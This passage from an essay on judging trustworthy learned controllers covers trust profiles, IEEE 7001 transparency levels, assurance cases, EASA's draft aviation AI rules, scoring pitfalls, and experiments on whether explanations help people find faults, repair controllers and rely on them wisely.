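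The paper concedes that metrics for assessability are less standardised than those for ability. Fidelity illustrates the difficulty, since the faulty copy of the MountainCar controller would have scored highly on it without ever getting the car out of the valley.

### Privacy and fairness as part of the specification

NIST lists privacy and fairness among its characteristics of trustworthiness, but Máté and colleagues leave them out of the core. They reason that the two pillars compare a system's behaviour with its intended behaviour, whatever that is. Privacy and fairness limit what anyone should intend, so they belong in the specification. Suppose a vacuum cleaner with a camera sends pictures of its owner's home to advertisers, as its maker designed it to. It could do well under both pillars. If the specification forbids sharing the pictures, the same behaviour is a failure of validity,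 and showing that it doesn't happen is a matter of assessability.

This keeps the core short, but the score then depends heavily on who writes the specification, and a privacy rule they leave out won't affect it. The boundary is also debatable, because a good specification forbids collisions as well as leaks, yet safety is always one of the nine characteristics and privacy isn't.

### A robot vacuum with two profiles

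The paper gives the example of a robot vacuum cleaner judged by its users and by certification agencies. Users want it to clean the whole floor, return to its charging dock and free itself when stuck. If it has a camera, they also want the pictures to stay private. They are content with simple status messages. Certification agencies want documented failure rates, evidence of electrical safety, a security analysis, compliance with European data protection law, and logs of who has had access to the data.

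For the users' profile, Máté and colleagues remove safety, security and accountability, add privacy, and define the rest in household terms. Validity means floor coverage, room recognition and the share of trips on which the robot returns to its dock. Explainability means how well users understand messages about why the robot stopped or missed an area. Interpretability means the accuracy of the room map and the predictability of the cleaning schedule. They then grade each characteristic by level. In their example, coverage above 80% is level 1, above 90% level 2, above 95% level 3 and above 98% level 4.

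They remove safety because vacuum cleaner users largely don't think about it. That is sensible when describing what users' trust depends on, but it describes the machine's trustworthiness poorly, because someone who has never thought about battery fires still has an interest in not having one. The example supports certification agencies more than separate profiles, since an agency checks things that matter to users whether or not they ask about them.

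Máté and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs empirical validation, and plan case studies in fields where failures matter more. They also suggest that stakeholders check whether the scores correlate with their own trust in the system. This check could mislead, because if people trust a bad robot for its friendly voice, a sound score should be low despite their trust. It would be better to check whether systems with higher scores later fail less often, and whether their users can better tell when to rely on them.

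### Grading transparency with IEEE 7001

The transparency levels in the table come from IEEE 7001, a standard published by the engineering association IEEE. The standard has separate scales for five groups: users, the general public and bystanders, certification agencies, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. Each scale runs from 0, for no transparency, to 5. The scale for users is roughly as follows.

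| Level | What the user gets |
|---|---|
| 1 | Written or similar information, with general principles and example situations |
| 2 | Interactive training in which to rehearse using the system |
| 3 | An answer to "why did you just do that?" |
| 4 | An answer to "what would you do if this happened?" |
| 5 | A continuous explanation that adapts to the user's needs and situation |

Suppose a robot vacuum cleaner comes with a manual that describes typical situations, which meets level 1. Its app lets the owner practise by sending a simulated robot around a simulated flat, which meets level 2. When the real robot returns to its dock early, the owner can press a button and read "battery at 12%", which meets level 3. The owner can't ask what the robot would do if someone left the door to the stairs open, so the grade for users is 3. If the robot keeps no record of its movements or decisions and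 offers investigators nothing else, its grade for accident investigators is 0.

A buyer can use the same scales in advance to state which level each group needs. Investigators might need only a low level for a toy but would need detailed logs from a hospital robot.

The scale for users describes the kind of explanation available, but an assessor still has to check whether the explanation is accurate. The robot might display "battery at 12%" whenever it turns back early, even when the cause is a faulty sensor. Even an accurate explanation may not help much, as Towers and colleagues found when they told people a Ms. Pac-Man agent's next action and asked them to identify its goal.

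### How an assurance case works

A profile lists the evidence, but someone still has to argue that the evidence is enough. Engineers do this with an *assurance case*, which starts from a claim about a particular system in a particular use. They split that claim into smaller claims until they can support each with evidence, and they state the assumptions behind the argument. An assessor then looks for weak points, such as evidence that doesn't support its claim or smaller claims that could all be true while the main claim is false.

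Suppose a warehouse cart has a learned controller that chooses its speed and direction. A safety filter overrides the controller and brakes fully when the distance to the nearest obstacle falls to the stopping distance. The main claim is that the cart is acceptably safe to carry goods in this warehouse at up to 2 metres per second.

| Smaller claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| It stops before reaching any obstacle it has detected | A proof with a barrier function, and brake tests | The brakes slow it by at least 4 metres per second every second |
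| It detects people and shelves in time | 3,000 staged encounters without a miss | The staged encounters resemble real ones |
| Staff can tell when it is misbehaving and stop it | A trial with warehouse staff | Everyone on shift has had the training |
| Someone will notice if conditions change | Monthly brake tests and a log of emergency stops | Somebody reads the log |

An assessor might ask where the engineers tested the brakes and learn that they tested them on a dry floor, although rain often blows into the loading bay. The proof would then no longer support the claim, as with the vehicle on the wet road. The engineers can redo the proof for weaker brakes, or keep the cart out of the loading bay and narrow the claim to exclude it.

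The 3,000 encounters support a miss rate below about one in a thousand. In a warehouse with 200 encounters a day, that rate would still allow a miss every five days. Whether this is acceptable depends on how badly a collision would hurt someone, and a person with the authority to make that judgement has to decide.

Nobody needs to understand the cart's neural network to check most of this case. Understanding matters in the third row, where staff have to recognise odd behaviour, and it could help if the log contains emergency stops that nobody can explain.

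Engineers also write such cases for real learned controllers. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) cites a safety case for a reinforcement learning component in an autonomous vehicle and a reusable pattern for arguing that a model is interpretable enough. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control* is a case study, with explainability as its goal, of an agent trained to manage aircraft in a simulation of London's area control centre. The simulation draws on data from more than 20 million flights. The agent comes from Project Bluebird, a partnership between the Alan Turing Institute, the University of Exeter and NATS, which runs en route air traffic control in the UK.

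### What European aviation regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) is turning a profile of this kind into regulation. On 10 November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a proposal containing detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, written in response to the European Union's AI Act. On 3 June 2026 it published Proposed Issue 03 of its concept paper on AI, which sets out the agency's thinking ahead of formal rules.

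The previous edition of EASA's concept paper, published in March 2024, defines AI explainability as the capability to give people understandable, reliable and relevant information about how an AI application produces its results, in the right amount of detail and at the right time. Like ISO/IEC's definition, this one depends on the audience, but the mention of timing is particular to control.

EASA also distinguishes kinds of explainability by audience. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for assisting Air Traffic Controllers* (2026) describes three kinds in EASA's guidance: one for developers, one for people who use the system in operation, and one for governance and maintenance afterwards. The 2024 concept paper puts explanations for users in its chapter on human factors and the other two kinds in its chapter on AI assurance, next to the evidence that developers built the system properly.

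Explanations are a small part of what EASA wants. In a paper for a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, EASA lists four themes: assurance of the AI and its data, transparency and explainability, human oversight, and ethics. It wants evidence that the system performs its function safely within a declared *operational domain*, the conditions in which it is allowed to operate. This evidence includes robustness tests, controls on how developers chose and labelled the data, and monitoring after the system enters service.

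According to *On the Applicability of Safety Nets* (2026), applicants need numerical bounds on a model's performance on unseen data, verification against a formal specification, and evidence that its behaviour stays stable across the operational domain, including in rare cases. Testing alone can't provide all of this, because no finite set of tests covers a large domain. EASA's approach thus includes most of what supporters of demonstrated behaviour want, along with explanations, data controls and oversight.

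### How the demands rise with automation

EASA sorts applications by how much the person hands over.

| Level | What the AI does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information in the background | Does not interact with it directly |
| 1 | Supports the person's perception, analysis or decisions | Decides |
| 2 | Makes some decisions or takes some actions automatically | Works with it and oversees it |
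| 3 | Carries out operations | Intervenes little in real time, or not at all |

The Bluebird agent is British, so EASA's rules wouldn't bind it, but it is a useful test of the levels. It would be at Level 1 if it suggested a heading to a human controller, Level 2 if it sent the heading to the aircraft while a controller supervised, and Level 3 if it sent the heading and nobody had to supervise. The level depends on the agent's job, so the same network could be used at all three.

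More objectives apply as the level rises. Waller's slides from November 2025, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, show some ethics objectives starting at Level 1 and others only at Level 2. From Level 2, an applicant also has to show that the person can realistically supervise, and EASA warns that placing a human "in the loop" is not enough. At Level 3, there may be nobody present to supervise. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an unsigned essay on the concept paper's opening chapters, describes two substitutes in Proposed Issue 03. Either a remote person steps in when the system raises an alert, or an independent system monitors it.

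Level 3 also changes who needs explanations. When nobody is in the cockpit to read explanations during the flight, engineers and accident investigators probably need more detailed ones than before.

The evidence required also depends on risk. EASA says a tool may need no qualification if people fully and independently verify all its output, but it should be qualified if people rely on that output without such a check. A scheduling assistant could be quite opaque if a planner checks every timetable it produces. Nobody can check each action of a controller that acts many times a second, so by the same reasoning the evidence has to cover the controller itself.

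### Whether the rules cover reinforcement learning

The November 2025 proposal does not cover reinforcement learning, although Waller's slides count it as a type of machine learning. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* gives the proposal's scope as supervised and unsupervised machine learning at Levels 1 and 2, with reinforcement learning to follow later. A network trained to imitate an expert's recorded actions would presumably be covered, since such imitation is supervised learning, but the same network trained by trial and error would not.

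According to EASA's announcement (2026), proposed Issue 03 addresses reinforcement learning, Level 3 AI, and AI based on explicit logic. For reinforcement learning, one likely difficulty is bounding performance on new data, because the usual bounds assume that new data come from the same source as the training data, whereas a controller's own actions determine which states it encounters next.

In September 2026 both documents were still proposals. Comments on Issue 03 had closed on 12 August. Unmanned Airspace had reported that a second proposal, to add the general framework to the rules for each part of aviation, would come in 2026. EASA's September paper doesn't list one among its recent publications, though *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported on 10 September that the agency was moving towards such requirements. For now, a company that wants to fly a controller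 trained by reinforcement learning has draft guidance but no finished European AI specifications.

### Why a single score misleads

A regulator or buyer with nine entries for each of several products may want to reduce each set to one number. In *Towards a holistic approach for AI trustworthiness assessment*, Mattioli, Sohier and colleagues (2023) convert each measurement to a scale from 0 (the quality is absent) to 1 (fully satisfied) and then combine the results, for example with an average. They accept that nobody can strictly measure trustworthiness because, unlike length, it has no reference quantity for comparison.

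Suppose one system scores 0.99 for reliability, 0.99 for security, 0.95 for transparency and 0.20 for safety. Its average is

(0.99 + 0.99 + 0.95 + 0.20) / 4 = 0.78

A second system that scores 0.75 on everything averages 0.75, so the dangerous system wins.

Giving safety more weight helps only a little. If safety counts for 30% and the other three qualities share the rest equally, the first system's score falls to 0.744 and it loses. But if its safety score rises from 0.20 to 0.23, it wins again. Any weighted average lets strength in one quality offset weakness in another, even though no amount of transparency makes up for a robot that injures people.

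Mattioli and colleagues trace the problem to the weighted sum, which treats the criteria as independent when they often interact. They suggest the *Choquet integral*, which gives weights to groups of qualities as well as to single ones. Suppose that reliability, security and transparency together deserve a weight of only 0.2 in the absence of safety. The first system scores 0.20 on safety and at least 0.95 on the other three qualities. It gets full credit for the 0.20 that it reaches on every quality, but the next 0.75, which it reaches only on the other three, counts at a weight of 0.2. Its total is 0.20 + 0.75 × 0.2, or 0.35, plus less than 0.01 for the two scores of 0.99. The second system still gets 0.75, so it correctly ranks higher. With nine characteristics, however, there are 510 groups to weigh, not counting the empty group and the full set. Mattioli and colleagues described this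 step as work in progress.

A simpler reply is to set minimum levels. If a regulator requires at least 0.70 on every characteristic, the first system fails because of its safety score, whatever its other scores are. The regulator can set different minimums for different uses and compare the passing systems one characteristic at a time, much as Máté and colleagues compare vacuum cleaners.

A system can clear a minimum score of 0.70 by luck. If it succeeds in 72 of 100 test runs, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.63 to 0.81. The regulator can require the lower end of that range to clear the minimum, which also gives companies a reason to test more. Someone must also decide what 0.70 means for safety. A minimum such as "no more than one serious injury per ten million hours" is easier to defend than a fraction, because people can argue about whether that injury rate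 is acceptable.

According to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*, EASA seems to be considering a limited trade-off in which a system that makes operations safer overall could qualify for assurance requirements one level lower than usual. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic kinds of failure, and the requirements could not drop below a set minimum.

### Paperwork and behaviour

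Supporters of demonstrated behaviour can object that a profile gives too much weight to documents. Several of the metrics that Máté and colleagues list concern records, such as the completeness of an audit trail. Even testing coverage measures how much someone tested, not how often the system passed. Suppose one delivery robot hits something on one trip in 1,000 and keeps excellent logs, while another hits something on one trip in 10,000 and keeps none. A regulator that requires a minimum level of accountability would approve the first robot and reject the second, although the second hits things a tenth as often.

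Applicants' freedom to choose how they meet objectives makes this worse. EASA sets the objectives, but there are no regulatory guidelines on the tools and methods for meeting them (Werner, 2026, *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation*). Two companies could claim to meet the same objective with evidence of very different strength, and the company with the worse controller might do better because its evidence is better written.

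Defenders can reasonably reply to the example of the two robots that nobody could know the second robot's collision rate without records. Showing with 95% confidence that the rate is at most one in 10,000 trips takes about 30,000 trips without a collision, and someone has to record those trips and their conditions. IIHS could compare Waymo with human drivers only because Waymo publishes its mileage. People outside the company depend on such documents for evidence about behaviour.

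This defence doesn't apply to every document. A polished manual may help users without giving any evidence of how often the robot crashes. An assurance case helps to distinguish documents that are useful to users from evidence about crashes, because each piece of evidence has to support a stated claim and an assessor can ask what would follow if it were missing. EASA likewise says that its themes work best together rather than "as separate checklists", and suggests that authorities ask what they can review directly and what needs independent assessment. It is harder to predict whether authorities will have the staff and expertise to do this well.

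Regulators could eventually test the objection with their own data. EASA expects monitoring to continue after a system enters service, so regulators should be able to compare each system's profile at approval with its later incidents. If the entries for logs and explanations predict fewer incidents or faster repairs, that would justify keeping them in the approval decision. Otherwise, regulators would have reason to give more weight to tests of behaviour, though they might still want the logs for investigating accidents.

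## What understanding adds to evidence of good behaviour

Regulators don't yet have the incident records that could show whether explanations should count in approval decisions, so for now the case for them rests on arguments and experiments. Suppose a company is choosing between two warehouse carts that have passed the same 3,000 staged encounters and have the same braking proof. One has a controller that an engineer can read in an afternoon, and the other has a large neural network. The readable cart is worth a higher price only if understanding it lets someone do something useful that the tests and the proof don't. The most likely candidates are finding faults, repairing them, and judging when to rely on the cart.

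### Why behaviour might be enough

The argument against paying more starts from the reasons for judging controllers by their behaviour. Tests and proofs provide direct evidence of what a controller does. Someone who reads the controller still has to work out what the closed loop will do, and may get it wrong, as many of Siu and colleagues' participants did. Understanding therefore adds little for someone who already has good evidence of behaviour, and the company would improve safety more by spending the money on further tests.

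*Dave...I can assure you ...that it’s going to be all right* (Israelsen and Ahmed, 2019), a survey of ways to influence people's trust in machines, describes a related argument about delegation. People hand a task to a machine to avoid the reasoning it requires, so they lose much of the benefit if they then have to study the machine's reasoning. A supervisor mainly needs to know whether a subordinate will do the job as intended, and the same could be true of someone supervising a robot.

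Both arguments assume that the company already has good evidence of behaviour, but such evidence is good only for the conditions it covers.

### Why it might not be

Suppose the cart with the neural network slows down at the loading bay, where people tend to step out from behind lorries. During training, a yellow line crossed the entrance to the bay, and the network learned to slow down at yellow lines. The cart passes every test because the line is always there. The braking proof also holds, since it covers only obstacles that the cart has detected. If someone later paints over the line, the cart will enter the bay at full speed.

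No number of tests with the line in place could distinguish this cart from one that slows down because of the bay. An engineer who could see that the cart's speed depended on the colour of the floor could predict the failure and test for it.

A controller can be proved to meet every requirement someone thought to write, and pass every test someone thought to run, for a reason that doesn't hold in other conditions. People who know the reason can ask where it stops holding. Amitai, Amir and Avni (2024) point out in *ASQ-IT* that specifications can also contain mistakes. Some leave parts of a system uncovered, and others are so weak that every system meets them. For example, a cart that can carry only 200 kilograms always meets the requirement "Slow down when carrying more than 500 kilograms", however it drives.

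Learned controllers can rely on the wrong cue. TU Darmstadt's *Current RL agents consistently learn shortcuts* describes game-playing agents whose performance drops when researchers make the games simpler. A person who had learned the game itself would presumably find a simpler version easier.

But the researchers exposed those shortcuts by running the agents on altered games, which is a test of behaviour. One trial on a repainted floor would likewise have revealed the cart's fault, though somebody would have had to think of repainting the floor. Understanding the system might suggest that idea, and if the idea turned out to be wrong, the company would have wasted only one test.

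It also might not give the engineer the idea, because the engineer has to notice the yellow line among everything else that affects the network and realise that it matters. Experiments are needed to find out whether people do notice such things.

### Finding a fault that the score hides

In an early experiment, described in *Counterfactual State Explanations for Reinforcement Learning Agents via Generative Deep Learning*, Olson and colleagues (2021) trained two neural networks to play Space Invaders, in which a ship at the bottom of the screen shoots at descending aliens. They hid the ship from one network, so it had to play without seeing its own position. With enough training, it scored almost as well as the normal network.

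Sixty people, none of them experts in machine learning, watched a video of each network playing the game and said which one had a malfunction. They then studied 20 explanations, ten for each network. Each explanation showed a moment from the game and a changed version in which the network would have acted differently, with the changes highlighted. For half the participants, a generative model drew the changed version. The other half saw a real frame from a library of 25 million recorded steps, which the software chose because the network represented it similarly to the original moment.

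| | Generated images, before | After | Real frames, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Picked the flawed network | 57% | 90% | 63% | 47% |
| Also named the flaw | 0% | 60% | 0% | 17% |

In the generated images for the flawed network, the ship never moved, which suggested that its position did not affect the network's choices. The real frames often differed from the original moment in many irrelevant ways, and participants found them confusing. The drop from 63% to 47% could be chance, but the gap between 90% and 47% is unlikely to be. Both groups had the same amount of practice, so the gap suggests that the content of the explanations made the difference. The generated images were more useful than the real frames even though they were less accurate pictures of the game, with blurs and missing bullets.

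Olson and colleagues chose the flaw because people couldn't see it in the videos. They had tried other handicaps first, and several were obvious from behaviour alone. A network that couldn't see half of the screen played only in the other half. The experiment is good evidence that an explanation can reveal a fault that people miss when they watch, but it doesn't show how many real faults are like this. Participants also knew that one of the two networks had a malfunction, and they chose the hidden object from a list of four.

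### Explaining why a robot failed

Singh, Alabdulkarim and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agents Using World Models*, ran a randomised study on a different task, working out why an agent had already failed. Some learned controllers come with a *world model*, a network that predicts what will happen after each action. The researchers trained a second, reverse model that takes the action a user wanted and generates a picture of what the world would have had to look like for the agent to choose it.

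Seventy people watched videos of a simulated robot that failed to make coffee properly, in a fictional world where the ingredients included lava. Before each run, the researchers had changed something in the robot's surroundings. All participants also saw four snapshots from each video. Next to each snapshot, the 37 people in the explanation group saw a generated picture of what the robot had expected. To explain the failure, participants chose one of four objects and one of four verb phrases, so a random answer had a 1 in 16 chance of being right.

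| What the researchers changed | Correct with explanations | Correct without |
|---|---|---|
| Removed an object the robot didn't need | 27% | 3% |
| Moved an object it needed | 86% | 33% |
| Blocked an object it needed | 62% | 27% |
| Removed an object it needed | 84% | 42% |
| All four cases | 65% | 27% |

The explanation group did better in every case and took no longer. The effect is large, and because people were randomly assigned to the two groups, differences between them are unlikely to explain it.

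It is less clear how much the participants understood about the controller. If the generated picture has a cow where the snapshot has only grass, someone can answer "the cow is missing" by comparing the two images, and it is reasonable for an explanation to make that easy. However, the researchers trained the robots to be brittle and made sure that one of the four snapshots showed the moment when the robot went wrong. An accident investigator might also start from a known failure, but an engineer deciding whether to approve a cart doesn't know whether there is a fault at all.

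Singh and colleagues also suggest that users could use what they learn to rearrange the robot's surroundings so that it succeeds, but they didn't test this.

### Searching through recorded behaviour

Amitai and colleagues developed ASQ-IT, a tool that lets people ask for video clips of an agent doing particular things. On a simulated motorway, a user might request clips that start with the car in lane 1 behind another vehicle and end with it in lane 4. The tool translates the request into a temporal logic formula, searches a library of recordings and returns the clips that match. The menus allow 30,000 different requests for this simulation.

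The first of two studies tested whether members of the public could use it. The researchers recruited 40 people and analysed the answers of 38, who matched requests to clips or written descriptions. On four of the six questions, about 90% answered correctly, when guessing would have got 25%. Most mistakes came from confusing "behind" with "in front of" or from misreading the constraints on what happens during a clip. Siu and colleagues' participants found similar logic much harder, but they had to judge every plan a formula allowed, whereas these participants only had to recognise one example.

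In the second study, thirteen graduate students had to work out what triggered a fault. The researchers built a car that drove normally until it was in lane 2 and above another car on the screen, when it started trying to hit other vehicles. The students first watched two clips of the fault and proposed explanations, then used a tool to check their explanations. Eight used ASQ-IT and five used HIGHLIGHTS, which plays a fixed selection of moments that its algorithm rates as important.

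Four of the eight ASQ-IT users gave the exact trigger as their final answer, compared with one of the five HIGHLIGHTS users. If the tools were equally good, a gap at least this large in favour of ASQ-IT would occur almost a third of the time, so the totals are weak evidence. The changes during the task are more informative. On a scale from 0 to 3, the ASQ-IT users' average score rose from 1.0 to 1.9 while they checked their ideas. The HIGHLIGHTS users' average fell from 2.0 to 1.4, and three of them abandoned the right trigger for a vaguer one. They complained that they couldn't find the clips they needed to rule anything out, and one said that even 100 more videos wouldn't help, "because I need to refute."

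The numbers are tiny, and one of the researchers sat with every participant. HIGHLIGHTS users also began with better guesses, so they had less room to improve. Still, it makes sense that people test an idea better when they can choose the evidence.

ASQ-IT treats the controller's network as a black box and organises recordings of its behaviour. Someone who favours demonstrated behaviour could therefore cite the result as support, since it suggests that people find faults by searching behaviour well, without knowing how the network works. Someone who favours understanding can reply that the students ended up with a rule about when the car misbehaves, which is a kind of understanding. Both are right, and the distinction might not matter to a buyer. But the study gives no reason to think that access to the network's workings would have helped.

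*Beyond Value* (2022) comes closer to testing that. In this study, AI researchers examined an agent that played a complex strategy game by searching through possible futures. They could inspect the predictions the agent made during its search and write rules that those predictions should obey. They found flaws that nobody had known about, whereas the faults in the other studies had been planted. But to credit the inspection, we would also need to know how many flaws the same people would have found by testing the agent's play for as long.

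### Repairing a controller

Someone who finds a fault usually wants to fix it, and a description of the controller might help with this even if no person studies it closely. Tappler, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues (2025), in *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement*, present a method called LEGIBLE, which works in three steps:

1. Run the policy and extract simple rules that describe what it does or avoids. One rule for Pac-Man was, in effect, "don't go north if there is a wall to the north and no food there".
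2. Extend each rule to similar situations, using relations that a person has supplied. In Pac-Man the compass directions are interchangeable, so the same rule should hold for east, south and west.
3. Force the policy to follow the extended rules and check whether its reward goes up. If it does, the policy had learned the right thing in one situation but failed to apply it in the others.

The software then combines the rule sets that raise the reward most and keeps them as a permanent correction, without changing the network. The table gives average rewards for four of the 11 tasks.

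| Task | Original policy | Trained twice as long | Corrected by rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small Pac-Man level | 1,024 | 1,018 | 1,269 |
| Full-size Pac-Man level without capsules | 785 | 796 | 1,195 |
| Fast version of motorway driving | 48 | 74 | 194 |
| Driving through an intersection | 11.5 | 11.7 | 12.7 |

The correction beat extra training on all 11 tasks. On the fast motorway task, the gain calculated from the averages is about 303%, though the paper gives 273%.

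Randomly generated rules performed surprisingly well. Extended rules revealed a weakness more often than random ones in all six Pac-Man levels, but less often in three of the five driving tasks. Tappler and colleagues suggest that their relations may not fit those driving tasks well, or that the policies there had other kinds of faults. Random rules are less useful for explaining a weakness because the rules in a set are unrelated to each other.

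No participants read the rules in this experiment. People contributed the knowledge that north and east are alike, and the software did the rest by trial and error. The results are good evidence that a partial, readable description can help repair a network, but they don't show that a person's understanding of it does. Engineers can also repair a policy without any explanation. Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues (2024), in *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data*, did so using data from fuzz testing, in which software generates many varied test cases.

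### A benchmark for repairs

*Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs* (Rachum, Amitai and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a benchmark, EvalXRL, to compare explanation methods directly by how much they help with repairs. It would give a broken controller and one explanation method to a coding agent, which is a language model that can read files, run experiments and retrain the controller. The agent could use the method as often as a set budget allowed, then submit a repaired controller.

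The researchers would plant the faults themselves, so that every method faces the same ones. In one example, a controller collects treasure on a small grid, and the researchers set its discount factor to 0.3 instead of 0.99. A reward is multiplied by the discount factor for each step of delay. A large treasure worth 10 points, four steps away, should count for 10 × 0.99⁴, or about 9.6. With the fault it counts for 10 × 0.3⁴, or about 0.08, while a small treasure worth 1 point, one step away, counts for 0.3. The controller therefore collects small treasures nearby instead. Other faults include a data-centre temperature sensor that reads 5°C too high. A fault can also occur without any mistake in the code, as when a cooling controller trained only on summer weather has to work in winter.

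The score for a repair is

(repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

where each term is a controller's performance at its task. If the broken controller scores 40, a healthy one scores 100 and the repaired one scores 85, the repair score is 45/60, or 0.75. The benchmark would report scores between 0 and 1, and would also keep a version without those limits, because a repair that makes things worse should not look the same as one that does nothing.

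A score of 0.75 alone doesn't show that the explanation helped, since a good coding agent might have fixed the fault without it. So Rachum and colleagues include a baseline in which the agent has no explanation method and must work from the code, the controller and the simulator. If the agent scores 0.50 that way, the explanation method added only 0.25. They also include a "cheat oracle" condition, in which the agent receives a plain description of the fault. If it scores 0.90 there, the missing 0.10 reflects the difficulty of repairing the fault rather than diagnosing it.

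They predict that at least one explanation method will make repairs worse for at least one fault. A method might accurately show a symptom unrelated to the cause and mislead the agent. This is plausible because the real game frames in the Space Invaders study seemed to confuse people. They also cite an earlier test on language models in which no explanation method beat the baseline without explanations.

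The baseline makes this a much better test than most, because it measures what an explanation adds for someone who can already run and inspect the controller. However, the results may not apply to people. A coding agent reads long tables of numbers easily and may have little use for a picture, so Rachum and colleagues suggest a follow-up with about 12 experienced engineers. The agent may also remember common bugs from its training. Each method comes as a package of documents and tools, so a clear manual could raise a poor method's score.

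EvalXRL is so far only a design. The paper describes a pilot as the immediate next step, but none appears to have been published by early December 2026.

### Trust, reliance and what each test measures

Most people who work with a controller will never repair it, but they do have to decide when to step in. An explanation could be valuable if it improved those decisions. For Miller, improving them means making trust warranted, so that people trust a sound controller more and a bad one less.

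Researchers mostly measure trust with questionnaires, in which people rate statements about how reliable or predictable a system seems. Miller calls the result *perceived trust*. He uses *demonstrated trust* for reliance, which is whether people choose to use the controller or do the job themselves. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly distinguishes trust, a psychological state, from overreliance, the behaviour that results from too much trust.

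People's stated trust in a system can differ from how they act when using it. Israelsen and Ahmed describe an earlier experiment in which feedback about a system's performance tended to raise people's stated trust, but their behaviour didn't match their ratings. Israelsen and Ahmed conclude that designers should try to influence what people do with a machine rather than how they feel about it. Miller would measure both behaviour and feelings, because people may refuse to adopt a system that they rely on sensibly but dislike.

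Even a measure of reliance can mislead. Suppose a controller would fail in 10 runs out of 100 if nobody intervened, and two operators each step in 10 times.

| | First operator | Second operator |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped in during a failing run | 9 | 1 |
| Left a failing run alone | 1 | 9 |
| Stepped in during a good run | 1 | 9 |
| Left a good run alone | 89 | 81 |

Both operators rely on the controller 90% of the time and might well give it the same rating on a questionnaire. But the first prevents nine failures and the second only one. The second operator steps in during 10% of the failing runs and 10% of the good ones, as one would expect from someone who intervened at random in 10% of runs.

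Counting correct decisions doesn't solve the problem. The first operator makes 98 and the second makes 82, but an operator who never interrupted a run would make 90. Researchers should therefore report both the share of failures that people catch and the share of good runs that they interrupt. How to weigh the two depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. If a missed failure does 50 times as much harm as a needless interruption, the first operator's mistakes do as much harm as 51 needless interruptions, and the second's do as much as 459.

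Schmidt and Biessmann (2019), in *Quantifying Interpretability and Trust in Machine Learning Systems*, propose a score for a related problem. They divide the information a person's answers share with the model's answers by the information they share with the true answers. A result above 1 means the person follows the model more closely than the truth. They used the score on people who sorted books and film reviews. It needs a known right answer for every case. Miller adds that the score measures agreement with the model, which isn't the same as choosing to rely on the model.

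Miller prefers experiments in which participants do a task with a measurable result, choose whether to rely on a system, and lose something if they trust the wrong one. The researchers vary how trustworthy the system is. In one version, participants use an explanation method to get to know two agents, one better than the other. They then choose which agent will do each new task, without seeing its answer first. A good explanation method should lead them to choose the better agent more often. The loss can be small, such as a missed bonus of a few pence, though Miller warns against applying the results to decisions with much higher stakes.

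### Whether explanations improve reliance

Few recent studies of controllers meet all four conditions. In the coffee study, Singh and colleagues gave participants a trust questionnaire at the end, and the explanation group reported significantly more trust, even though every robot they had seen had failed at its task. These participants had become better at diagnosing failures, but there is no evidence that they had become better at deciding when to use the robot. The explanations seem to have raised their trust when they should have lowered it. Alternatively, the participants may have been rating the explanations, since one of the statements was "I am wary of the tool". The study can't distinguish these possibilities because it included neither a working robot nor a choice about whether to use one.

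*Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) has a more encouraging result. People gave feedback to a learning agent and then judged whether the update had made its policy better or worse. Some saw no demonstration of the new policy, while others saw it in the same situation as before, in a random situation, or in one chosen to show how the old and new policies differed. The last group was significantly better at judging updates, especially when the policy had got worse, and its trust matched the policy's quality more closely. As with ASQ-IT, though, the help consisted of well-chosen examples of behaviour.

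In a simulated driving study with 232 people, *Improving Human-Autonomous Vehicle Interaction in Complex Systems* (2025) examined how errors in a car's explanations affected people's confidence in its driving and their preference for relying on it over taking control. It concludes that accurate explanations matter for both. The preference for relying on the car was also stronger when the driving was difficult, and weaker when people thought that harm was likely. These are stated preferences, so they don't show whether anyone would have taken control at the right moments. If errors in the explanations don't affect the driving, a wrong explanation could even lead people to take control from a car that drives well.

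*Modeling Trust Dynamics in Robot-Assisted Delivery* (2025) measured whether participants let a robot deliver medicine or steered it themselves by remote control. When the robot failed, it offered a short explanation, a long explanation, an apology with a promise, or a denial. This is a good way to find out which message makes people willing to use the robot again. But the robot's chance of success was fixed at 75% regardless of the message, so the messages could change how often people handed over a delivery without making the robot more reliable or helping people predict which deliveries would go wrong.

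Evidence from fields other than control is no stronger. *Engaging with AI* (2025) tested explanations of AI advice in high-stakes decisions. Written and visual explanations each slightly improved how well people's reliance matched the quality of the advice, but neither improvement was statistically significant.

There is some evidence that explanations make trust better founded when they are well-chosen demonstrations, but very little when they describe how the controller works. The evidence is limited partly because few researchers have given people both a good controller and a bad one and let them choose.

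### An experiment that could settle it

Most participants in the fault-finding studies knew there was a fault. The studies also rarely compare access to a controller's workings with an equal amount of extra testing. A decisive experiment would make that comparison with participants who don't know whether there is a fault.

Researchers would start with a few dozen controllers for the same machine, such as the warehouse cart, that all pass the same tests and have been proved to meet the same specification. A separate team would plant hidden faults in some of them, such as slowing down for yellow lines, without telling the assessors how many faults there were or what kinds they were. Planted faults may differ from real ones, so the set should also include controllers whose faults were discovered only during use, along with the evidence available before use began.

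Every assessor would get the specification, the proof, the test results, a simulator and the same number of hours. One group would get nothing else. A second would also see the controller's workings, either as readable code or as a network with explanation tools. A third would get placebo explanations taken from a different controller. The first group could spend all its time on new tests, while the second would have to give up some testing to read, so the comparison would account for the time that understanding takes as well as its benefit.

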